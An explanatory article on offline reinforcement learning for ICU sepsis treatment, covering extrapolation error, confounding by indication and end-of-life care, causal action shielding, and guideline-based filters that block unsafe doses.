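# Safety mechanisms for offline clinical reinforcement learning: causal action shielding, propensity weighting and conservative Q-learning

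## What is offline reinforcement learning in medicine, and how can it harm patients?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that maximize the total reward. The program usually learns by trial and error. Nobody can let it experiment on critically ill patients, so offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past records that show each patient's condition, what the clinicians gave, and what happened next. It produces a policy, which is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every patient state.

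A policy learned this way can be badly wrong, and it has not been tested on patients when it is first used in care. Researchers use several techniques to lower that risk, including causal action shielding, propensity weighting and conservative Q-learning. Ren and Liao (2026) combined these three in one system in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, though each technique is older than that paper. Their purpose is easiest to see in the problem on which researchers have tried them most often.

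### The sepsis set-up

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Clinicians support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. When fluids alone are no longer enough, the patient is in septic shock, for which *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports a hospital mortality of over 40%. Clinicians still debate how to balance the two treatments, and practice varies widely. Learning from records is conceivable only because of this variation, since similar patients have received different doses.

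In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented the AI Clinician, from which most later work on sepsis descends. They took their training data from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston, and described each stay as a Markov decision process. Such a process has five parts:

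- The state is the patient's condition at one moment. The AI Clinician built it from 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age, and sorted the results into 750 groups.
- The action is the treatment over the next four hours: one of five fluid levels combined with one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 choices. The lowest level of each is "none".
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, for a given present state and treatment.
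- The reward is +100 at the end of the record if the patient survives for 90 days and –100 if the patient dies. Nothing counts in between.
- The discount factor, written γ, shrinks a reward for each step by which it lies in the future. Here it is 0.99.

By convention, each record runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2022, *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*). Each patient's record therefore has at most 18 decisions, one for every four-hour step.

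"Markov" refers to the strong assumption that, once the present state is known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Two patients with the same 48 values may differ in many important ways, and the AI Clinician's developers conceded that the data only partly capture the true physiological state.

Later studies have kept the same basic setup but changed the details. Ren and Liao use 44 variables without grouping them, and let both doses vary continuously. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, count deaths in hospital instead of deaths within 90 days. Such choices can affect the results. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, Luo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the reward and the scoring method, and that in some configurations a random policy scored higher than reinforcement learning.

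### From records to a policy

The behaviour policy is the pattern of treatment that the clinicians followed in the records, though nobody wrote it down as a policy. If they gave a low dose to 60% of the patients in some state, the behaviour policy assigns that dose a probability of 0.6 in that state.

To improve on the behaviour policy, a program needs to score each treatment in each state. The score is the Q-value, written Q(s, a): the expected total future reward of giving treatment *a* in state *s* and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning, the method at the centre of this field, estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy by repeating one update over the records:

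$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward and *s′* is the state that followed. The right-hand side, called the Bellman backup, sets the value of a treatment now to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best-scoring treatment at the next step. In practice, the program averages over all records of the same state and treatment, or fits a neural network to them. Repeating the update carries the reward at the end of the record back to earlier decisions. For a patient certain to survive, the last decision has a value of 100, the one before it 99, and the first of 18 about 84. The finished policy gives the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state.

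The backup builds one estimate from another, a procedure known as bootstrapping. Only the final reward is observed, so every earlier estimate depends on the later estimates being right, including those for treatments that hardly any patients received.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. In a separate database, Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) called the system a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device, because they had evaluated it only on old records.

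### How a policy leaves the data behind

Take a single patient state with 1,000 recorded decisions, and score survival as 1 and death as 0.

| Dose | Records | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 70% |
| Medium | 396 | 72% |
| High | 4 | 100% |

Suppose the true survival rate under the high dose is 50%. All four patients who received it survived, which at that rate happens one time in sixteen. Plain Q-learning compares the observed survival rates of 0.70, 0.72 and 1.00 and picks the high dose. If a hospital followed this policy, 50 of every 100 such patients would die, compared with about 28 under the medium dose.

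The algorithm is working correctly here. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved that Q-learning on a fixed set of records converges to the best policy for a world in which the recorded frequencies are the true probabilities. Because the records show no failures of the high dose, it never fails in that world.

An accident with a one-in-sixteen chance has many opportunities to occur in a full model. The AI Clinician has 750 states and 25 treatments, which make 18,750 combinations. Its training set held roughly 200,000 decisions, or about ten per combination on average, but clinicians use some treatments much more often than others. Some rare treatments will look better than they are, and others worse. The Bellman backup takes the maximum estimated value, so it selects overestimated treatments and passes over underestimated ones.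 As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, the resulting policy can be persistently overoptimistic even if the errors are not biased upwards on average.

If a program that could experiment overestimated the benefit of a high dose, it would give the dose, record the deaths and soon lower its estimate. An offline program learns only from existing records, so it can't correct its estimate this way.

Komorowski and colleagues knew of the problem and discarded every transition that occurred fewer than five times, which would have removed the high dose from the table. In their 2019 reply, they report that clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, almost a third, the system recommended a treatment that clinicians had given at most 5% of the time. Five occurrences is also a low minimum, because if the true survival rate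 is 50%, all five patients will survive by chance one time in 32.

In the example, the policy has left the support, which is the set of combinations of patient state and treatment that the records contain often enough to learn from. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) sets a threshold ε and forbids the learned policy any treatment to which the behaviour policy gives a probability below ε. With ε at 1%, the high dose (0.4%) is forbidden and the medium dose (39.6%) is allowed. The constraint limits which treatments the policy may use but not how often it uses them, so the policy could still give the medium dose to everyone.

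Neural networks make the problem worse because they return a value for any dose, including doses no patient in the records received. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error, and note that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad without similar data. More records of the same kind do not fix this. When Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot, the learned policy performed terribly while its estimated values were large and positive, and adding samples did not correct the mismatch. Giving some records more weight than others does not solve the problem either, because reweighting cannot reconstruct a combination that is absent from the data (*Frictional Q-Learning*, 2025).

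### How the error reaches earlier decisions

Suppose that four hours before the state in the table, the patient could have received treatment A, which leads to that state, or treatment B, which leads to a different one where a well-documented therapy saves 75% of patients. Clinicians have used A and B thousands of times each. The Bellman backup gives A a value of 0.99 × 1.00 = 0.99, and B a value of 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74. So the policy chooses A and then the high dose, which reduces the patient's chance of survival from 75% to 50%.

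The mistake now affects a decision with plentiful records, so a check that only counts how often clinicians gave A in the earlier state would miss it.

Kumar and colleagues express the general case as a bound. Let ζ be the distance between the estimated and the true optimal Q-value, let δ be the fresh error made in the current round of updating, and let *k* number the rounds:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')]$$

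Each round can therefore carry over the worst error from the following step, multiplied by γ, and add a new one. When γ is 0.99, the carried error shrinks by only 1% per step, so an error of 0.50 at the last of 18 decisions can still be 0.42 at the first if the policy steers towards the overrated state at every step.

Experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this problem is not only theoretical. They trained two programs at the same time, with the same algorithm and data, to control a simulated hopping robot. One program generated the data by acting, while the other learned only from that data and performed much worse in every trial. When a program learned only from recordings of an expert, it soon departed from the expert's actions in favour of untried ones that it overrated, and its value estimates diverged. These experiments involved simulated robots rather than patients, and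 the algorithms dated from 2018 and had no safeguards. Still, good records alone did not prevent these errors, and hospital records are messier than the expert recordings.

### Unsupported and unsafe are different things

A treatment is unsupported if the records contain little evidence about it, and unsafe if it harms the patient. A treatment can have one property without the other. The high dose in the table has both, so the example can wrongly suggest that any treatment rare in the records is dangerous.

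A treatment can be safe even if it is unsupported. A better drug combination that only a few clinicians have adopted would look the same in the records as a reckless one, because both are rare. A policy limited to supported treatments will never recommend the better combination, so future patients will miss its benefit.

The opposite case, in which clinicians give a harmful treatment thousands of times, is more worrying. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues mention that doctors give fluids, often in excess, to improve blood pressure and urine output in the short run, which may harm organ function and reduce survival later. Such a treatment has excellent support in the data, so a rule against rare treatments won't block it. Recognising the harm requires a causal comparison between what happened to patients who received the treatment and what would have happened to the same patients otherwise,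 which a large number of records cannot provide by itself.

### What has to be true of the records

Spear and colleagues argue that judging a new policy from old records is a problem of causal inference and needs the same three assumptions.

Consistency means that a treatment in the records is the same as the treatment the policy would order, so a patient who received it had the outcome they would have had if the policy had ordered it. Grouping doses into levels makes this assumption less plausible. The AI Clinician's top vasopressor level includes every dose above 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so two patients with the same recorded action may have received quite different amounts.

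Positivity requires that every treatment under consideration had a non-zero chance of being given in every relevant state. This assumption underlies support, and it becomes harder to satisfy as treatment decisions accumulate. Eighteen successive choices among 25 combinations allow about 10²⁵ different courses of treatment, and any database contains only a tiny fraction of them. The Markov assumption makes the task manageable by letting a program assess each step separately, but the result is then reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds.

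The third assumption is that there is no hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that patients in the same recorded state who received different treatments were otherwise comparable. The assumption has to hold at all 18 steps, but clinicians learn new things about a patient every hour, and much of that never enters the database. Bootstrapping also spreads the error from a confounder at the ninth decision to the values of the eight decisions before it.

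Of the three assumptions, only positivity can be checked by counting, and only roughly. Spear and colleagues tried an indirect test of the others. If the recorded variables explain how clinicians assigned treatments, then weighting the records accordingly should make the treatment groups look alike. Passing this test is necessary for a valid comparison but does not guarantee one. They could not show that the groups were balanced in the standard sepsis data, and at longer horizons the weights became too erratic for the test to be informative. They conclude that either the published sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the available diagnostics cannot assess them, and that the studies cannot be called statistically robust in either case.

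### Two ways in which clinical records mislead

The most common hidden confounder in medicine is severity of illness. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so the treatment looks harmful, a problem called confounding by indication. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes experienced doctors who treat aggressively when they sense a severe underlying condition that the chart does not show.

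In a hypothetical example, half the patients in one recorded state are sicker than their data suggest. Compared with mild treatment, aggressive treatment raises survival from 40% to 50% among these patients and from 80% to 85% among the others. Clinicians give it to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the rest. In the records, 57% of aggressively treated patients survive, against 72% of those treated mildly, so aggressive treatment appears to lower survival by 15 percentage points. Yet 67.5% of all patients would survive if everyone were treated aggressively, and only 60% if everyone were treated mildly.

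da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the discrepancy as a difference between observing a treatment and intervening to give it. With *u* for the hidden factor and *R* for the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s)$$

The first line averages over the patients who received the treatment, four-fifths of whom are sicker in the example. The second averages over everyone in the state, half of whom are sicker. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the second average, but Q-learning estimates the first. More records would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not correct this bias.

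A related effect appeared in the dispute over the AI Clinician. Critics pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the clinicians did. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the scoring method discards every patient who received a drug, so it scores the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. This explanation is convincing, and it also shows how easily a dangerous policy can earn a good score.

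The other confounder arises near the end of life. Clinicians reduce or stop vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when the patient, the family and the team have agreed to turn to comfort care. The database records the falling dose but not the decision. Ren and Liao call this the palliative confounder. They cite findings that the share of deceased intensive-care patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%, so one hospital's practice may be a very poor guide to another's. Guidelines call for more support as lactate, a blood marker of failing circulation, rises. In the records, however, very high lactate may go with falling doses, because some of these patients are no longer receiving treatment meant to save them. A model that copies this pattern would reduce support for a patient who badly needs it and whom everyone still hopes to save,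 a failure that Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry.

The AI Clinician's developers tried to remove such cases before training by excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer on them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This proxy is sensible but coarse, because it misses patients whose dose the team lowered without stopping it, or whose treatment the team chose not to escalate.

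The two kinds of confounding can bias an estimate in opposite directions. Severity makes high doses look worse than they are, while withdrawal of treatment makes low doses look worse because death often follows them. A model trained to imitate clinicians still learns to give those low doses. Without knowing which effect dominates in a given state, one cannot tell whether the learned value is too high or too low. The confounding also affects each of the three techniques differently.

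Causal action shielding withholds past treatments from the model so that it cannot copy them. It does not block any treatment, unlike a "shield" in much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning, which checks a policy's output and removes or replaces treatments judged unsafe. A plainer term for that kind of shield is an action filter. In Ren and Liao's system, causal action shielding changes the model's input, propensity weighting changes how much each record counts, and conservative Q-learning lowers the value estimate for treatments that are rare or absent in the records.

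## What does hiding past treatments from the model achieve?

Ren and Liao apply causal action shielding in the encoder, the part of a neural network that condenses the input into a list of numbers. Their encoder reads the 44 state variables at the latest six steps, which cover 24 hours, but not the treatments clinicians gave during that time. The networks that propose the next dose, estimate propensities and estimate Q-values all use the encoder's output. The Q-value network also receives the treatment whose value it estimates, but no network receives earlier doses.

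Ren and Liao compare this system with a Medical Decision Transformer (MedDT). A Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, continues a record of decisions much as a language model continues a text. At each step it takes as input the return-to-go (the total reward still to come), the current state, and all earlier states and treatments. Training minimizes the squared difference between MedDT's predicted doses and the doses clinicians gave.

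A model can do well on that objective by always repeating the last dose. Suppose a patient receives 0.20 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute at five steps in a row and 0.30 at the sixth. The model predicts four of the five doses after the first exactly and misses only the sixth, the one step where a clinician changed the dose. Ren and Liao call this shortcut action leakage.

Leakage also lets the palliative confounder directly affect the policy, because a model trained to continue sequences learns to continue the falling doses of patients in comfort care. A shielded model can't do this because it never receives those doses.

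### Better prediction, worse decisions

The idea that an extra input can make a policy worse comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well because the light and the braking coincide, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. Relying on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it is called causal confusion.

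Their main experiment tested the effect of giving a network the expert's previous action. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks, two in simulated control and three in video games. One network in each pair also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the unmarked image. All the networks predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. But when they had to act for themselves, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed altogether. In Pong, the network with the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

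de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a simulated driving study by Wang and colleagues. There, a policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, yet it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

So a low prediction error on clinical records doesn't rule out that a model is copying past treatments. MedDT's error in predicting clinicians' doses was less than a seventh of the shielded system's. Action leakage could explain this gap, but so could a simpler difference, that MedDT is trained only to imitate clinicians while the shielded system also has other objectives.

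de Haan and colleagues did not propose deleting the previous action as a general cure. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the right subset by letting the policies act or by asking the expert what to do in selected states. Patients rule out the first kind of search. Clinicians could answer questions about recorded cases, but in the video games such questions proved ineffective.

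### Copying without seeing the actions

A model may be able to infer past actions that were hidden from it. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied imitation policies that received a short history of observations but no actions. They argue that such a policy becomes a copycat, repeating the expert's last action, when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations make past actions easy to recover. For example, when a car is waiting at a red light, two successive camera frames reveal that the driver was braking. Predicting that the driver will keep doing the same is right at every moment except when the light turns green, so a policy that learns this rule never drives off.

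The experiments used six simulated robots, with only joint positions as input. In all six tasks, when a policy received two successive observations, its actions were easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's actions were from the expert's earlier ones. Some policies trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

Wen and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table shows the average reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The methods in the last two rows also include a general limit on how much information the policy can draw from its input.

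| Input to the policy | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 1300 | 275 | 587 | –79 | 363 | –38 |
| Two observations | 1750 | 293 | 565 | –64 | 592 | 820 |
| Two, with training to erase the last action | 1629 | 322 | 607 | –55 | 1310 | 795 |
| Two, with training to erase only what the next action does not share | 2150 | 1086 | 671 | –54 | 1296 | 1250 |

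A policy that receives only the current observation can't copy its previous action, but in five of the six tasks it did worse than the policy that could, because one frame doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. Erasing all information about the previous action gave mixed results. The most reliable method worked by removing only the information about the previous action that was irrelevant to the next one and keeping the rest.

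The policy in the second row is "shielded" in Ren and Liao's sense, since it receives a history of states and no actions, but it still copied past actions. Patients are less predictable than simulated robots, so a model would recover a vasopressor dose from blood pressure less exactly than it would recover a joint force from two positions. Still, the encoder may carry information about the doses even if they are left out of the input.

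### Why a policy should not learn from its own doses

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, identify a separate danger that arises only when a model acts on its own predictions. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats that choice as if the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

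Suppose 10% of patients in some state have moved to comfort care, but the records don't show which ones. In a given step, clinicians stop the vasopressor for 90% of these patients and for 5% of the others. When a clinician stops the drug, the probability that the patient is in comfort care rises from 10% to 67%. When a policy stops the drug, by error or by chance, the probability stays at 10%, because the policy had no access to the family's decision. A model that treats both cases alike will count its own mistake as evidence of comfort care, which makes it more likely to withhold the drug at the next step too.

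Ortega and colleagues express the difference with two formulas. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what happened afterwards:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first applies when an informed expert chose the action, and the second when the model chose it. The second omits the factor P(a | θ), which makes the choice of action evidence about θ.

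They also simulated a gambling task with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert that the models imitated chose the best machine 60% of the time. Models that used the first formula tended to repeat their own early choices, and two of the three runs shown settled on a wrong machine. With the second formula, all three runs moved towards the best machine.

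This argument supports Ren and Liao's worry about past doses, but it does not support deleting those doses. The second formula still contains *a*, in the factor P(o | θ, a), because interpreting an observation properly requires knowing which treatment preceded it. Shielding removes this context along with the false evidence.

Keeping one and dropping the other is hard with old records. In the training method that Ortega and colleagues recommend, the model chooses an action and an expert then says what they would have done, but records alone provide no expert to ask. If the model's dose differs from the recorded one, the rest of that record no longer shows what would have followed, and another patient who did receive the model's dose may differ in the hidden factor. More data doesn't help. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021 and said that any solution needs assumptions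 about the hidden factor. If the records contain the reason for each treatment, however, the two formulas agree, so a reliable entry for comfort care would remove this particular danger without any shielding.

### Two patients with the same blood pressure

A model without treatment history must give the same recommendation to two patients whose current readings match, even if they need different treatment. For example, two patients in septic shock may both have a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, the usual target, and identical other readings. One is on a high dose of vasopressor that is holding up a failing circulation, and the pressure may collapse if the drug is stopped. The other maintains the same pressure without the drug. Recommending a high dose exposes the second patient to an unnecessary drug, recommending none endangers the first, and a medium dose may be wrong for both.

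The missing history also distorts what the model learns. Take equal numbers of both kinds of patient, with these hypothetical figures:

| Treatment so far | Share given a high dose next | Survival with a high dose | Survival with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| None | 10% | 80% | 85% |

With the history visible, the right choice is to continue the drug for the first group and withhold it from the second, and 67.5% of all patients survive. Without the history, the model can't tell the groups apart. Most patients who receive a high dose next come from the first group, which is sicker, so in the pooled records 53% of patients survive with a high dose and 79.5% with none. Q-learning therefore recommends no drug for anyone. Survival drops to 30% in the first group and 57.5% overall, below the 66% that the clinicians achieved.

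The database records earlier treatment, which is a hidden confounder only because the model's designer withheld it. An encoder that reads 24 hours of states may recover some of this information, for instance if the states show that the first patient's pressure was 45 before it suddenly rose. But the more accurately the encoder reconstructs the doses, the less it is shielded from them.

### What causal inference requires

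Statisticians have long treated this as a basic point. When treatments follow one another, exchangeability has to hold among patients with the same history so far, a condition called sequential exchangeability, which Hernán and Robins set out in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). *OrthoGen* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the effects of successive treatments, defines that history explicitly. In simplified notation:

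$$A_t \perp Y[\bar a] \mid \bar H_t, \qquad \bar H_t = (\bar Y_t, \bar X_t, \bar A_{t-1})$$

Here *A* is the treatment, Y[ā] is the outcome a patient would have under the treatment sequence ā, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The history contains past outcomes, past and present measurements, and past treatments. Shielding deletes the past treatments. The assumption can still hold only if, given the recorded states, past treatments either don't influence the next treatment or are irrelevant to the outcome.

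In intensive care both are doubtful. Clinicians usually start from the current dose and adjust it. Earlier doses also change the measurements that guide later ones, a pattern that UC Davis' *Treatment-Confounder Feedback* explains. For example, a vasopressor raises blood pressure, which then influences the next dose and also predicts survival. An ordinary regression on all the doses at once cannot handle this, because leaving out blood pressure confounds the comparison, while including it blocks the part of the earlier dose's effect that works through blood pressure. The University of Oxford's *Time-varying confounding* credits Robins with the solution in 1986, a step-by-step calculation called the g-formula. Q-learning also works step by step, so it can handle the feedback if it has an adequate history at every step.

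Shielding would be justified if the Markov state were a complete summary of the past. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the Markov assumption permits this compression but does not replace exchangeability. The assumption also doesn't require leaving treatments out. *Constructing Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Infinite-Horizon Settings* (2014) points out that a researcher can include previous treatments in the state where necessary.

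### Past doses as a clue to what nobody recorded

Past treatments can also carry information that appears nowhere else in the record. For example, a clinician may have raised the dose because the patient's skin looked mottled, but not recorded that observation.

The earlier example of confounding by indication shows how much such traces can reduce bias. There, aggressive treatment seemed to lower survival by 15 percentage points, although it helped everyone, because clinicians gave it mostly to the sicker patients. Now suppose the model is also given earlier treatment choices, each made independently, with the same probabilities as the current one and no lasting effect. Among patients whose last treatment was aggressive, the apparent harm shrinks to 8 points. Almost all patients with five aggressive treatments in a row are sicker, and among them aggressive treatment appears to raise survival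 by just under 10 points, very close to the true benefit for sicker patients.

The independence assumption overstates how much past doses reveal if clinicians mostly continue the previous dose, because five identical doses may then reflect one judgement instead of five. Past doses are also evidence of a hidden illness only when clinicians chose them. Doses that the policy ordered would reveal nothing about it, for the reason that Ortega and colleagues give. Treatment history is therefore most informative when the policy makes its first recommendation for a patient, and becomes less so as the policy's own doses fill the record.

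### What happened when researchers removed the history

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how treatment history affects sepsis policies. They trained a deep Q-learning network on 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III, in one-hour steps, with five levels each of fluid and vasopressor. In one version, the state included the total fluid and vasopressor the patient had received up to the previous step, while the other version left these totals out.

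Without the treatment totals, the network recommended a vasopressor at every time point. Its recommended use of vasopressors was 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as with the totals, and its recommended use of fluids was 1.7 to 3.1 times as high. When Lu and colleagues changed the type of network that summarized the patient's history, the version without the totals recommended the maximum dose of both treatments most of the time.

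The proposed explanation is cumulative harm. Too much fluid can flood the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart and circulation. Clinicians give less to patients who have already had a lot, and these patients tend to do worse because of the earlier treatment. Without the past totals, the model associates low current doses with poor outcomes and predicts that giving more would help. In the two-patient example, the error ran the other way and made the drug look harmful. The direction depends on whether heavy past treatment leads clinicians to give more or less at the next step, so a shielded policy won't necessarily err on the side of caution.

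Lu and colleagues compared recommendations, not patient outcomes, and could not know the best policy. Even with the totals included, their network recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them. Its results also varied with the random starting values, especially when the totals were missing. Ren and Liao's system penalizes treatments that are rare in the records, which Lu and colleagues' network did not, so the increase might be smaller there. Still, recommending a vasopressor for every patient every hour is plainly wrong, and the theory predicts this kind of error. Lu and colleagues name treatment history as the one area where their results give clear guidance, and they note that all three earlier sepsis studies with deep Q-networks had left it out.

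This result is consistent with the robot experiments. A network that imitates an expert can lower its error by copying the last action. Copying doesn't help plain Q-learning, because its target is future reward, so shielding can improve it much less. Ren and Liao's system falls between the two because the network that proposes doses is trained partly to raise the Q-value and partly to match the clinicians.

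### Treatments that remain in the state

Hiding the list of past doses still leaves some treatment information in the input, because some variables counted as patient measurements partly record treatment. Lu and colleagues used a state with no ventilator flag and, in the version without history, no fluid total, but it includes the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which clinicians set. It also includes the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, which rises with the vasopressor dose. A patient on a high dose can therefore have a worse SOFA score than an untreated patient with the same blood pressure.

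Ren and Liao do not list their 44 variables, which come from a pipeline that follows the AI Clinician's. They describe them only as vital signs, laboratory results and demographics, so it is unclear how much treatment history their shield removes. If the state includes fluid totals, ventilation or the SOFA score, the model still receives some of that history, which weakens the shield's protection against copying but also makes the two-patient problem less severe. The last version of Lu and colleagues' network suggests that such partial information isn't enough to prevent overtreatment, since it had both the oxygen setting and the SOFA score and still overtreated.

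### When hiding the history makes sense

Removing an input is safe when it doesn't affect the outcome. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that an algorithm built to ignore spurious inputs closed at least 99.8% of the performance gap in a simulated balancing task, where the researchers had added the spurious inputs themselves and knew which ones they were. A vasopressor dose from four hours ago isn't spurious, since it affects the patient's blood pressure now and may affect the heart for days.

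Shielding is therefore easiest to defend when the model mainly imitates clinicians, doses rarely change, and the current measurements capture everything important about earlier treatment. A treatment that leaves the body quickly, does no cumulative harm and barely influences the next decision might meet these conditions, but fluids and vasopressors in septic shock do not.

It might be possible to use the treatment history for learning but withhold it from the final decision. Lu and colleagues note that some variables are necessary to avoid bias but may be poor inputs to a treatment rule. In Ren and Liao's system, the networks for propensities and Q-values could receive past doses while the network that proposes doses did not. This would correct the pooled survival rates in the two-patient example, but the policy would still have to treat both patients alike. The selective method of Wen and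 colleagues could do better there because it keeps any information in the last dose that helps predict the next one. But it would also keep the signs of comfort care, since one withdrawn dose predicts another.

Shielding doesn't remove comfort care from the data either. Suppose that of 100 recorded patients with very high lactate, 30 are in comfort care and receive no vasopressor, while the other 70 receive 0.40 micrograms per kilogram per minute. An imitating model whose inputs include past doses can largely separate the two groups. A shielded model lacks that information, so it minimizes squared error by predicting 0.28 for everybody, which is 30% too low for the patients whom clinicians are still trying to save. Shielding stops the policy from continuing a particular patient's decline in dose, but withdrawal of treatment from some patients can then lower the recommended dose for all patients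 who look similar.

Ren and Liao's shielded system raised its doses as lactate rose, while MedDT lowered them. The two systems differ in their training objectives as well as their inputs, so this comparison can't establish that shielding caused the difference. A direct test would be to retrain the shielded system with past doses restored to its inputs and everything else unchanged, but Ren and Liao do not report one.

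## How can dangerous treatments be blocked using past records alone?

Causal action shielding lets a policy recommend any dose. Blocking dangerous doses requires an action filter, which checks each recommendation before it reaches the patient.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) brought such filters to reinforcement learning and called them shields. The method builds a shield from a formal rule about what must never happen and an abstract model of the states each action can lead to. A program treats the rule and the model as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the agent can still avoid breaking the rule, and the shield blocks every action that could leave that set.

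A filter needs a model of how treatments change a patient's course, because harm often appears several steps after a treatment. Halving a vasopressor dose may do no visible damage in the first four hours but still start a collapse that no later dose can reverse. Engineers can supply such a model for a warehouse robot, whose movements follow known mechanics, but nobody has one for sepsis, which is why researchers turned to the records to learn these effects.

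A robot can also usually stop when a shield blocks its plan. Stopping is not a safe default for a patient in septic shock, because giving nothing is one of the 25 treatments and may be the most dangerous. A patient can therefore die because a filter blocked a treatment they needed, as well as because it allowed a harmful one.

### Rules from clinical guidelines

The most direct substitute for a model is a list of rules written by clinicians. Let A_F(s) be the set of treatments that the rules permit in state *s*. The filtered policy gives the permitted treatment with the highest Q-value:

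$$\pi_c(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A_F(s)} Q(s,a)$$

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1.3 million clinic visits by people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. Its four rules forbid starting metformin or SGLT2 inhibitors when kidney function is below set levels, GLP-1 drugs after pancreatitis, and sulphonylureas in patients over 70. Where a rule applied, clinicians had followed it in at least 98.1% of visits. A policy trained with ordinary deep Q-learning followed the rules in 88% to 94% of visits, depending on the rule, and one trained with conservative Q-learning followed them in at least 98.7%.

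The filter therefore blocked few of the conservative policy's actions, and that policy's estimated score moved only from 3.65 to 3.70. The ordinary policy's score rose from –3.06 to –0.19, but the filtered scores had a standard deviation of more than 3 across only three training runs, so the gain may be due to chance. Nambiar and colleagues also proved that the loss from filtering is limited by how often the unfiltered policy breaks a rule, so the loss is guaranteed to be small only when violations are rare.

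Learned policies for sepsis treatment seem to need blocking often. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) tested four constraints from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines on a benchmark derived from MIMIC-III. They first trained a policy with a penalty for breaking the constraints. Its violation rate was still 22.9%, the lowest of the methods they compared. A filter applied at the moment of treatment then changed about 21% of the policy's decisions and cut the rate to 0.4%.

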